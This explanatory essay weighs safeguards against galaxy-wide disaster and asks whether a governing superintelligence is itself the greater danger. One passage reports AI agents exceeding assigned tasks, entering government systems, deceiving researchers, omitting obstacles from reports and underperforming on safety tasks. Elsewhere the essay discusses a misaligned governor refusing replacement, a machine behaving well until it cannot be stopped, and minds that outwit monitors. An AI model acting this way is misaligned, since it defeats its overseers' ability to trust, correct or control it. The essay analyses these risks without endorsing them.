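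A more drastic proposal is to send the same programme to every star, so that each settlement does the same predictable thing. A central authority would send out updates about newly discovered hazards or better moral theories. Suppose each programme has a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster. Among a thousand settlements with independently written programmes, at least one would almost certainly fail. If all thousand had the same programme and behaved identically, the chance that none failed would be 99 per cent.

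That arithmetic assumes that identical programmes behave identically, which is doubtful. The same programme would encounter different planets, and copying errors would accumulate. The central authority would also be what Stone calls a dangerous single point of failure, because a corrupted update could ruin every settlement it reached. A commenter, OscarD, added that such uniformity seems bad for liberalism and for the variety of ways people might flourish, though security may require some conformity.

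Settlements might also come to agree without anyone arranging it. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, advanced societies might discover the same moral truths, much as separate civilisations discovered the same facts about triangles. Stone argues that even if moral realism is false, similar evolutionary pressures, similar AI systems or a shared interest in survival could lead societies to the same conclusion. They would only need to agree on whether to do things that might destroy everyone. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed.

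Moral convergence wouldn't restrict freedom or need an enforcer, but it would have to be almost perfect. If 99.9999 per cent of 100 billion settlements agreed, 100,000 would still disagree. Agreement also wouldn't stop a settlement that misunderstood the physics from running a dangerous experiment it thought was harmless.

Moral convergence could even make things worse. Some philosophers hold that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. If advanced societies all came to believe this, and suffering was widespread, they might agree that destruction was right. So convergence, like a shared programme, could push the risk towards either 0 or 1. It is reassuring only if there is already reason to think that societies would converge on caution.

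### Settlements that couldn't cause a disaster

Humanity could stay at home or settle only a few stars, but Stone rejects this because it would waste nearly all the resources of the universe. Ord suggests using those resources in ways that leave almost no settlement able to cause a galactic disaster. Some settlements might have no people, only machines that gather energy for a later project or run computers that produce happy experiences.

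A civilisation could avoid rebellion by sending out only machines with no goals of their own. But these machines would probably be self-replicating probes, and a copying error could turn them into the hazard they were meant to avoid. Their makers would have to build in strict error checks and perhaps limit the number of generations. The energy the machines gathered would also make the home civilisation more powerful than ever, so it would then need safeguards of its own.

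Other settlements might have people but only simple technology. They could enjoy farming, music and good medicine without large accelerators or advanced computers. They probably wouldn't stay that way, though. Humanity went from the first farms to the atomic bomb in about 12,000 years, and these settlements would have millions of years. A guardian would have to prevent an industrial revolution in every generation and deflect any asteroid the settlers couldn't. It would need to be at least as powerful as a travelling monitor, and the settlements would probably be much less free.

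Ord's third suggestion is for people to live inside virtual worlds that machines maintain, unable to affect anything outside them. Stone finds this practical if digital minds can have experiences, though the philosopher David Pearce denies that they can. Digital life would use energy more efficiently than biological life. The inhabitants could travel, build cities and start wars without endangering the galaxy. They could also run experiments that destroyed their simulated universe, as long as someone had saved a copy.

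The danger would then lie with the machines that maintained these worlds. They would control real power stations and computers, and they would have to stop the inhabitants from escaping through a flaw in the software. Someone would also have to check that no virtual world contained astronomical suffering, which would be harder to see from outside than a giant accelerator. People who wanted to walk on a real planet around another star would have to give that up.

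### The proposals against Stone's six conditions

The table compares the proposals with five of the conditions Stone set for a galactic government. It replaces the requirement to know every route to disaster with a test of whether each proposal would still help against a hazard unknown at departure.

| Safeguard | Travels with settlers | Hard to evade | Helps against unknown hazards | Detects violations | Can stop them |
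|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap with an enforcer | If its garrisons do | Unless settlements pool resources | If they need much energy | Large projects | Yes, if close enough |
| Cap that neighbours enforce | Yes | No | If they need much energy | From a distance | If enough neighbours join in |
| Travelling monitor | Yes | While it stays strongest | After an update | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed detectors | Yes | Uncertain | After an update | Yes | If help arrives in time |
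| Common constitution | On paper | No | No | No | No |
| Identical programmes | Yes | While copies stay alike | All settlements or none | No | No |
| Machines without people | Yes | Unless copies go wrong | Mostly | Only with a monitor | Only with a monitor |
| Simple technology | Only with a guardian | Only with a guardian | If they need advanced technology | Only with a guardian | Only with a guardian |
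| Virtual worlds | Yes | While the software holds | Mostly | By the host machines | By the host machines |
| Moral convergence | Yes | No | If it makes societies cautious | No | No |

None of the proposals meets the remaining condition, which concerns alien civilisations. Aliens wouldn't have signed the constitution or installed the monitors. An enforcer would have to dominate or negotiate with them, and they might share too little with humanity to accept its norms. Stone points out that the existence of aliens would weaken the case for caution, because a civilisation that stayed small might have no say in how others managed these risks.

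Several weaknesses in the table would matter less if settlements combined the safeguards. A cap would cover unknown hazards that need a lot of energy, a travelling monitor would enforce the cap locally, and detectors could send a warning if the monitor failed. The combination would still have trouble with an unknown hazard that needed little energy.

### Does the monitor have to be superintelligent?

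A monitor that only enforced limits on energy and matter would need good instruments more than great intelligence. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and check seals without knowing how to design a bomb. Recognising that a new kind of physics experiment is dangerous is much harder, because the monitor would have to predict the result, possibly from theories the settlers had discovered and kept secret.

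The monitor could avoid some of this work by forbidding anything too new. For example, it might allow only particle collisions no more violent than those cosmic rays already cause, which have happened countless times without disaster. The monitor would only need a list of measured limits to apply this rule.

Nielsen explains why such a rule would miss some dangers. His example is a form of water that would turn all other water solid. It would have killed us if it had ever appeared by chance, but its absence doesn't prove it impossible, because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction. Someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous arrangements on purpose. A self-replicating weapon poses a similar problem, since it could consist of ordinary materials at ordinary temperatures. A rule that banned every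 new arrangement of matter would ban nearly all of chemistry and engineering.

The settlers might also build a mind that is cleverer than the monitor and could fool it. Forethought's nightwatchman would supervise the creation of any new superintelligence and ensure that it either supported the nightwatchman or could not interfere. A less capable monitor could try to prevent such minds from existing by limiting the size of computers from the day the settlers arrived. The settlers would lose any science and medicine those minds could have produced. The limit might also be hard to enforce, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous mind might not need a building large enough to be noticed.

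The intelligence the monitor needs therefore depends largely on how much science remains to be done when the ships leave. Forethought expects humanity to know so much by then that its nightwatchmen will need no updates about new ways to destroy the universe. If so, an ordinary machine might be able to enforce the rules, even if it took a superintelligence to write them. Otherwise, settlers might discover a hazard that is easy to create and that their monitor couldn't recognise. Even virtual worlds would then be safe only if the machines running them never discovered the hazard.

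## The case that a governing superintelligence is the greater danger

If ordinary monitors couldn't recognise every hazard, a governing superintelligence might be the only machine that could. People can accept this and still oppose building one. They fear that a machine with unbeatable power over every settlement would do more harm than the disasters it guarded against, because the features that made it reliable would also make its faults permanent. Nobody could remove a governor that met Stone's six conditions, whereas a town can survive a corrupt police chief because a mayor or a court can remove him.

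### Goals that are wrong from the start

The makers might give the system slightly wrong goals and find out only after the ships have left. Suppose they order it to minimise the chance of a galactic disaster. That chance is smallest in a galaxy with no settlers, so the system could obey by sterilising every settlement it reached. If the makers add that it must keep people alive, it might do so by locking them in rooms. Each correction rules out one bad outcome, and the makers would have to think of every correction before departure.

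People usually find a machine's faults by using it, and then repair them. But if nobody could overthrow or manipulate a governing superintelligence, people could repair or replace it only with its consent. One with the wrong goals would have a reason to refuse, because its replacement wouldn't pursue them. Under Forethought's plan for a superintelligent nightwatchman, every probe that leaves a settlement must carry a copy of it, so the same wrong goals would spread to every star that people settled.

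Forethought concedes that perfect reliability isn't possible today but suggests that backups, error correction and formal verification might one day provide it. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification, would catch a programmer's mistake but couldn't show that the specification itself was right. For example, the nightwatchman must prevent astronomical suffering, so somebody would have to specify which beings can suffer, and philosophers have argued about that for centuries.

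Putting a superintelligence in charge can make even its small faults dangerous. People could ignore an adviser that was slightly too cautious about new physics, but a governor with the same bias could shut down every laboratory in the galaxy. A defender of the governor has a good reply about extreme faults, since a badly misaligned superintelligence might seize power whatever its job. If humanity is going to build a superintelligence anyway, only the additional danger of putting it in charge counts against the governor.

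Developers can't yet reliably keep today's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, within their instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026 because it had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes two other cases. Australia's prime minister said that in June an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending had got into a government website and three other government systems. And in cybersecurity trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers hadn't authorised in 10 of 122 runs. The institute judged that some tasks were set up in ways that made them difficult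 or impossible to complete, so the figure may not reflect how often this happens in ordinary use.

Later results are no more reassuring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. This matters for a governor because its makers would have to judge it largely by tests before departure. Thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks presented as safety research, though an OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model did so strategically. These findings settle very little about a superintelligence, since none of these models is one and engineers may have a long time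 to improve their methods before anyone launches a starship. But a more capable system might be better at hiding its faults.

### Obedience to the wrong people

Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because a system can be aligned with a few people instead of with everyone. Whoever chose the superintelligence's goals when the ships left would in effect rule every settlement for as long as the machines lasted. Better alignment techniques would make this easier by making the machines more reliably obedient to a would-be tyrant.

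Tyrannies on Earth have ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides or foreign armies invaded. Stalin died in March 1953, and that month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule of Romania collapsed in December 1989 when the army sided with the protesters. A governing superintelligence wouldn't age, its police would be copies of itself, and there might be no foreign power left to invade. Stone requires a system that nobody can overthrow, manipulate or evade, and those same properties would protect a tyranny.

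It's hard to see how the makers of a governing superintelligence could safely give settlers a way to overthrow it if it were tyrannical. A group that wanted to destroy the galaxy could use the same means against a good governor. Something would have to tell the two cases apart, and the destroyers would claim to be victims of tyranny.

Forethought agrees that nobody should trust any present government with such power, because surveillance technology that catches terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks engineers will probably be able, eventually, to build AI systems that provably do nothing except enforce a narrow code, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal without guarantees that strong. This is a large concession, since nobody can give such guarantees now. The guarantees would also protect settlers only from a nightwatchman that exceeded its orders. The orders themselves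 might be harmful, and proving that the system follows them would not establish who should give them.

Even a governing superintelligence that treated everyone well might be objectionable. Political theorists in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could turn cruel at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it. They call freedom from such unchecked power non-domination. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes it one of six tests of an authority. The others are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether others can correct it), subsidiarity (whether decisions stay at the lowest suitable level) and institutional resilience.

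Rost points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. An auditor can detect a minister's false accounts, and a judge can see through the minister's excuses, because neither is much less intelligent than the minister. If nobody could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, the auditor and the judge would become useless at the same time.

The objection from non-domination also applies to a galaxy without a governor. If any settlement could trigger vacuum decay, everyone would live at the mercy of every other settlement, however kind their neighbours were. A governor would replace billions of possible masters with one, and whether that makes people freer depends on how likely the governor is to turn on them.

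### Mistaken values that nobody can change

The people who chose the governor's goals might represent all humanity and mean well, and still be wrong. In 1780 the laws of Britain's Caribbean colonies treated enslaved people as property. Someone launching a nightwatchman then could have thought it restrained to order it only to protect property and otherwise leave people alone. It would have kept returning runaways to their owners long after everyone had come to find this monstrous.

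Forethought calls its own plan a lock-in event. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, but rogue settlers will get round or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought would therefore let legitimate authorities amend the code, for example after a universal vote, and make it final, if ever, only after careful reflection.

The nightwatchman would then have to know whose votes to count. If digital people can copy themselves, a settlement could win any vote by making a trillion copies of its citizens. A rule against counting copies would prevent this, but it might also deny the vote to people whom later generations would regard as full citizens. The makers would have to decide in advance whose votes count, or leave that decision to the nightwatchman.

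In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Aviel Parrack sketches a strong government that people could still amend. Parrack had long opposed strong governance of space, for fear of lock-in and tyranny, and still wants the government to have no more power than the dangers require. Machines that Parrack calls "servant angels" would hold all physical force. They would have few privileges and tight limits on their behaviour, and engineers would make them as verifiably virtuous as possible. Most people would be rich and free but unable to coerce anyone. The definitions of catastrophe and tyranny would be only softly locked in, so that later cultures could revise them under a continuing social contract.

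Parrack would rather humanity hand over power in stages, with the system offering further assurances each time, than build "a good god" and hope for the best. That seems much better than a single transfer, since people could learn from mistakes while they could still take the power back. The last stage is the difficult one, because a machine whose goal was to rule might behave perfectly until nobody could stop it. Its earlier good conduct would therefore be limited evidence of what it would do next. After the final transfer, people could amend the contract only if the enforcers honoured the amendment.

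Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and, ideally, the universe's expansion had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. If most lives come after that, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But Jelle Donders, another commenter on Stone's essay, estimates that our own group of galaxies won't be cut off from the rest of the universe for 100 to 150 billion years, seven to eleven times the universe's present age. Settlements within one galaxy could still reach each other after that, so a single settlement could destroy all its neighbours with no nightwatchman to prevent it. Forethought admits that switching off would also leave no nightwatchmen to prevent astronomical suffering.

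### One flaw in every copy

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket went out of control less than a minute after lift-off. It had a backup guidance unit, but the backup ran the same software as the main unit, and the same error shut down both within a tenth of a second of each other. A network of identical governing superintelligences would have the same weakness, because the more accurately it copied itself from star to star, the more likely each copy would be to share any flaw in the original.

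Forethought considers using several very different designs to enforce the same rules, but points out that using more designs makes it more likely that one is flawed. Whether variety helps depends on whether a flaw harms only the settlements using that design or endangers the others too. Suppose each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If all settlements use one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every governor is flawed. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the settlements, it's almost impossible for all ten to be flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent.

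Ten designs are safer than one if the flaw makes a governor tyrannical. The expected number of oppressed settlements is the same, but most of the galaxy would almost certainly stay free and might be able to help the rest. But if the flaw makes a governor miss preparations for vacuum decay, ten designs are nearly ten times as dangerous as one, because a single lapse could kill everyone.

Every settlement could instead have three governors of different designs that act only when at least two agree. The chance that two or more are flawed is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the chance that a single governor is flawed. But this again assumes that flaws are independent. Three teams who learned from the same textbooks might misunderstand the same piece of physics, and if one earlier superintelligence designed all three governors, they might share its blind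 spots.

### Causing the disaster it should prevent

Stone's governor must know every way a galactic disaster could happen. If each settlement has its own copy, that knowledge will be present at every inhabited star, including the many whose settlers would never have discovered it themselves. Anyone who broke into one copy could learn how to destroy everybody, and a copy whose goals had changed would already know how.

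Stone's back door, which would let a galactic disaster go ahead if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering, makes this worse. Somebody would have to judge when the suffering had become bad enough to open it. Suppose the governors of a billion star systems each make that judgement once a century, and get it wrong by opening the back door once in a trillion judgements. On average, this would happen every 100,000 years, in a galaxy that might otherwise have lasted for billions of years.

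The threshold is also easier to cross than it sounds. Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If settlers surrounded a similar star with wildlife parks that used all its light, and the animals there suffered as much as wild animals on Earth do now, the parks would produce as much suffering in about a hundred days as 600 million years of animal life on Earth. Some people would consider the parks beautiful and others an atrocity. A governor with strict orders might have to ban them, and one with a back door might destroy the galaxy because of them.

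The governor might also cause suffering. To predict what settlers would do, it might simulate them in such detail that the simulated people had feelings, and then run them through thousands of imaginary crises. A rebel who knew that the governor was trying to prevent suffering could threaten to create some. These risks are speculative, but so are most of the disasters the governor is supposed to prevent.

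### A rival that only wants to destroy

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone doubts that even a good governor would be safe from a bad rival, because destruction has always been more powerful than defence or construction. Countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. A superintelligence built to end astronomical suffering might have no interest in its own survival, so it could trigger vacuum decay. A benevolent superintelligence would therefore have to prevent such a rival from ever existing. As a remedy, Stone suggests a set of coordinated superintelligences that observe all activity across the galaxy.

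That remedy needs near-total surveillance, and it could also create the rival. With a governor at every star, the galaxy would contain a vast number of superintelligences that already knew how to cause a disaster and had no local authority over them. If one went wrong, it would be the kind of enemy that Stone thinks a benevolent superintelligence could not defeat. Stone has since come to expect that physics favours defenders, as Lukas Finnveden did in a 2025 comment on the essay. If they are right, the other governors could probably contain most of those that went wrong, but not one that could trigger vacuum decay.

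### What might happen without a governor

Parrack thinks strong government would be necessary even where defence is easier than attack. Where attack is easier, one settlement could destroy the others. Where defence is easier, every settlement survives, including one that tortures its inhabitants for millions of years. Its neighbours might launch a fleet to fight a just war and be unable to stop it. Settlers could safely do without strong government only if good societies tended to win by themselves, which Parrack thinks is unlikely, though humanity might manage anyway.

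If defence is easy, whoever controls a star system first can probably keep it. This is a strong argument for sending some government with the settlers, because nobody could impose one on them afterwards. It is also an argument for choosing that government very carefully, because a tyrannical governor would be as safe from rescuers as a society of torturers.

Parrack draws on "Can Goodness Compete?", a July 2025 talk in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if people solved the technical problem of alignment and then competed freely. One hopeful answer is that people with good values could copy whatever worked for everyone else. If a maker of paperclips grew powerful by building more ships, someone who wanted happy societies could build more ships too, and eventually use the resources to create those societies. The researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing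 assumption.

Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. He imagines "locusts", beings that want only to consume and expand. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. People who wanted to live in the galaxy couldn't copy this strategy without destroying it, so they would fall behind. They couldn't negotiate a slowdown either. Two ordinary rivals wasting resources in a race would both gain from one, but the locusts want to consume resources as fast as possible, so they would have no reason to agree.

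Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial restraint on competition, at least against locusts. He finds the necessary measures frightening. They might include bans on creating certain kinds of mind or limits on growth, and a government strong enough to enforce them could bring stagnation or totalitarian rule. He also allows that a galaxy of locusts might not be worthless, because conscious experience might come with the intelligence needed to build starships. How much locusts would gain by burning galaxies depends on the physics of travel and war, which he doesn't claim to know. If ships soon reach their top speed and defenders can hold what they have, the gain might be small.

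Carlsmith's argument is a reason to want some enforcement even if no galactic disaster is physically possible, but that enforcement doesn't require Stone's all-knowing governor. A rule against burning galaxies for speed would mainly require watching launches and large energy projects. Forethought's nightwatchman would enforce such a rule, and perhaps a simpler monitor could too.

### Comparing the two dangers

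A rough calculation helps show where the disagreement lies. Let extinction count as a loss of 1. Let *r* be the expected loss without a governor, *q* the chance that the governor turns out bad, *k* the loss under a bad governor, and *s* the loss under a good one. A governor is worth having if *qk* + (1 − *q*)*s* < *r*.

Suppose *r* = 0.6, *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If a bad governor is as bad as extinction, *k* is 1 and the left side is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, which is below 0.6, so the governor is worth having. If a bad governor is three times as bad as extinction, the left side is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68, and humanity should do without it. The answer changes at *k* = 2.6.

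Rearranging the formula gives the highest acceptable chance of a bad governor, (*r* − *s*)/(*k* − *s*). The table keeps *s* at 0.1.

| Badness of a bad governor (*k*) | Highest acceptable *q* if *r* = 0.6 | Highest acceptable *q* if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

People who mainly fear extinction could therefore accept a rather unreliable governor if they also think a lawless galaxy would probably destroy itself. But people who think a bad governor would cause astronomical suffering, and that such suffering would be a hundred times worse than extinction, should demand near certainty that the governor is good.

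*k* is an average over very different failures. Suppose the 20 per cent consists of a 14 per cent chance of extinction, a 5 per cent chance of a dull tyranny 0.4 times as bad as extinction, and a 1 per cent chance of astronomical suffering 20 times as bad. These contribute 0.14, 0.02 and 0.20 to the expected loss, so the least likely failure contributes the most. Adding the 0.08 that remains under a good governor brings the total to 0.44, and the governor is still worth having. If the suffering is 50 times as bad as extinction, the total rises to 0.74 and the governor is no longer worth having.

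Opponents of the governor can't rely on suffering alone, though, because a lawless galaxy might produce it too. A 2 per cent chance of suffering 20 times as bad as extinction would add 0.4 to *r* and bring it to 1. The governor would then be worth having even in the example where *k* is 3. The argument from suffering therefore depends on whether the governor makes such suffering more or less likely. It could prevent cruelty in billions of settlements, or impose it on all of them at once if it failed.

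The comparison so far has also unfairly favoured the governor by treating a lawless galaxy as the only alternative. The governor should have to beat the best alternative. Suppose that resource caps and monitors of ordinary intelligence would reduce the expected loss from 0.6 to 0.25. The governor's expected loss of 0.28 would then be worse, even if a bad governor were no worse than extinction.

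## How risk adds up across many settlements

Whether a superintelligent governor would be worth its dangers depends heavily on how likely a galaxy is to destroy itself without one. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone puts the chance at "effectively 100%" for a galaxy of many independent star systems. The reasoning is simple arithmetic, but its assumptions may not hold.

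### Small chances and large numbers

Let *p* be the chance that one star system sets off a galactic disaster in any given century. If *N* systems act independently for *t* centuries, the chance that none of them sets off a disaster is (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ.

If *p* is one in a billion, a single system would go 100 billion years on average before causing a disaster, about seven times the present age of the universe. But 100 million such systems accumulate a billion system-centuries in ten centuries, and the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in that time. Over thirty centuries, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

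When *p* is this small, the risk depends only on the product *pNt*, the expected number of disasters. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent when the product is 0.01 and 63 per cent when it is 1. Making every system ten times safer therefore reduces the risk as much as settling a tenth as many systems.

The formula gives the chance that somebody starts a disaster, which equals the chance of destruction only if the disaster reaches everyone. Donders suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could escape, because the distance between them would grow at almost twice that speed. Another commenter replied that speeds don't add up like this. Two probes that leave the same point in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light move at 0.94 times the speed of light relative to each other. A disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch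 both, unless the expansion of the universe had separated them first.

### Why six settlements may be safer than a million

Settlements also protect one another, which the formula leaves out. In a comment on Stone's essay in June 2025, Ord proposed a model that includes both effects. In the model, each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. If at least one settlement survives the century, its people can restore the rest. With *n* settlements, the total risk per century is roughly 0.1ⁿ + *n*/1,000,000. The first term is the chance that every settlement destroys itself in the same century, and the second is the chance that one of them destroys all the others as well as itself.

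| Settlements | All fail separately | One destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

The last two rows use the exact formula, because *n*/1,000,000 would wrongly give 100 per cent for a million settlements.

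Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but the safest number of settlements stays small under very different assumptions. If the shared risk were a thousand times lower, the safest number would rise only from six to nine, because each extra settlement cuts the local risk tenfold. Stone later adopted the idea of a safest number and added that people would have to keep revising it as they learned which hazards are real and how quickly the values of isolated settlements drift apart.

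A civilisation that exceeds the safest number of settlements can still be safer than one that stays on a single planet. With 1,000 settlements, the total risk is over a hundred times the minimum but still a hundredth of the risk on one planet. The risk to Ord's civilisation wouldn't return to its one-planet level until it had about 105,000 settlements.

The safest number of settlements may not be the best one either. Once the local risk is negligible, each century of life in one settlement carries a one-in-a-million chance of ending everything. Civilisation will therefore get through about a million of these settlement-centuries on average, however many settlements it has. A hundred settlements would last 10,000 centuries on average, and 10,000 settlements would last 100. If a century of life in one settlement is equally valuable in both cases, the expected value of the future is the same.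 Ord mentions this possibility as the worst case, in which settling other stars might bring no expected gain.

People who care about how long civilisation lasts should still prefer the hundred settlements. But for people who only add up the value of lives, delaying expansion gains nothing in this model unless someone uses the delay to make settlements safer. Halving the shared risk would double the expected value.

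### Sharing out an acceptable risk

Ord points out that accidents, which his common constitution wouldn't cover, multiply with the number of settlements. If people settled 100 billion star systems, civilisation would face as much accident risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. He considers this argument more robust than those about wars in space, since it doesn't require anyone to attack anyone else.

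The systems would have to divide the acceptable total risk among themselves. Ord thinks it might not be hard to bring the total down to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries. Divided among 100 billion systems, that allows each a risk of one in 10 trillion per century, which he is less sure anyone could achieve. Even a total of 1 per cent per century would be far too high for a civilisation that hoped to last, since it adds up to 63 per cent over a hundred centuries. To keep the total to 1 per cent over a billion years, each system's risk would have to be about one in 100 billion billion per century.

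Nobody would have to be 99.99999999 per cent certain of safety, however. Ord points out that the actual chance of disaster has to be tiny, but people can be much less confident that it is. For example, engineers might be 90 per cent sure that a safeguard makes disaster impossible, and fear that it is otherwise useless. The total risk across all settlements then can't exceed 10 per cent.

Ord also thinks that doubling a star system's population needn't double the chance that it destroys the galaxy, while doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the overall risk. In a well-governed system, other citizens and the police can stop a reckless person. But a galaxy may be only as safe as its most reckless system, because a whole system can decide not to bother with safety.

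Ord's view is plausible only if policing keeps pace with the population. If each resident had the same small chance of getting past the police, doubling the number of residents would almost double the risk. But if Ord is right, *N* in the formula counts governments, so a civilisation of a quadrillion people with a thousand governments could be much safer than one of a billion people with a million governments. Settlements could also become less independent by sharing laws or values.

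### When the chances aren't independent

Michael St Jules, another commenter on Stone's essay, suspected that Stone was treating events as more independent than they are. He compared the situation to repeatedly tossing a coin that is either fair or two-headed, without knowing which, and losing if it ever lands on tails. If the coin has two heads, the player will never lose, no matter how many times they toss it.

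A galactic hazard that may be physically impossible is like those coins. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the hazard is impossible. If it's possible, *p* is one in a billion across 100 million systems, as before. The chance of disaster can then never exceed 60 per cent. Each century without a disaster is also evidence that the hazard is impossible, because such a century is less likely if it's possible.

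| Centuries | Chance of disaster by then | Chance that the hazard is impossible, if no disaster has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 38% | 64% |
| 30 | 57% | 93% |
| 50 | 60% | 99% |

The chance of disaster within fifty centuries is 60 per cent. Averaging the two cases to set *p* at 0.6 in a billion, then applying the formula, would give 95 per cent. That figure is too high because averaging treats a single unknown fact about physics as if it were settled separately for each system in each century.

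St Jules's point can hold even if the hazard is possible, provided it is unlikely enough. If *p* were one in a billion billion, the chance of a disaster across 100 million systems in a billion years would be only 0.1 per cent.

A defender of Stone could reply that there are several possible hazards, and that civilisation is safe only if all of them are impossible. If three hazards each independently have a 40 per cent chance of being impossible, the chance that all three are impossible is only 6.4 per cent. But the hazards may not be independent. If defence is easier than attack across interstellar distances, for example, several kinds of weapon might fail for the same reason.

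St Jules's objection affects what it means to say that interstellar travel will "probably" doom the future. Stone joked that "probably" apparently meant a chance of just over 50 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that this could mean either that a little over half of all large civilisations destroy themselves, or that it's a little more likely than not that nearly all of them do. The second reading fits Stone's argument better, and under it there could still be almost even odds that galactic settlement is safe without any governor.

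Stone replied to St Jules that a galactic civilisation needs a coin that always lands on heads. If it survives far longer than the odds would suggest, it can become very confident it has one. But it would have to distinguish that coin from one that lands on heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time, and Stone wasn't sure how anyone could do that.

If the risk is one in a billion per system per century, a civilisation deciding whether to leave its home system would learn almost nothing from having survived there for a few thousand centuries. The table shows that ruling out a risk of that size with 99 per cent confidence takes 5 billion system-centuries of survival, and if the risk is real, civilisation has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. Physics could provide a safer way to find out. If physicists showed that vacuum decay was impossible, nobody would need to settle 100 million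 systems to test the idea.

### What it takes to survive indefinitely

Even a civilisation with no galactic hazards would eventually die out if it never had more than a few settlements, because at some point they would all fail in the same century. Ord notes that the number of backups only has to grow logarithmically, which is extremely slow, to give some chance of surviving indefinitely. *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives a technical treatment. With Ord's 10 per cent local risk, two settlements by the tenth century, four by the hundredth, six by the thousandth and twelve by the millionth would be enough. The chance that all fail in century *t* is then about 1/*t*², and the sum of these chances is finite even over infinitely many centuries.

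The same condition applies to any series of risks. If *h*₁ is the total risk in the first century, *h*₂ in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving every century is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)... If no century is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

If the risk of disaster were 10 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the risks would add up to 20 per cent, and civilisation would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. But if the risk were 10 per cent divided by the number of the century (10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 3.3 per cent), it would fall so slowly that the sum would grow without limit, and disaster would eventually be certain. Civilisation would still have about a 24 per cent chance of surviving the first 100 million years.

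Expansion makes the condition harder to meet, because the total risk is the risk per system multiplied by the number of systems. If the number of systems doubled every century, the risk in each would have to fall by more than half every century. If settlers instead spread in every direction at a steady speed, the number of systems would grow as the cube of time, and the risk in each would have to fall faster than 1/*t*⁴. The requirement eases once the settlers run out of new stars.

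Ord writes that humanity would have to cut its risk by some constant fraction every century, and may well need to make safety a permanent priority to do so. Such a reduction is enough but not necessary, since slower ones also work, as the 1/*t*² example shows.

### Will the risk ever become that low?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which humanity runs the same risk *h* of extinction every century. Humanity can expect to survive (1 − *h*)/*h* more centuries, which is four if *h* is 20 per cent and 999 if *h* is 0.1 per cent.

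In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent, the cut saves more lives from immediate disaster than if it is 2 per cent, but the survivors can expect a much shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. People who think the risk is high therefore can't conclude that reducing it is overwhelmingly important unless they also think it will soon drop, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent afterwards, the same cut would be worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, the cut would again be worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the safe period began.

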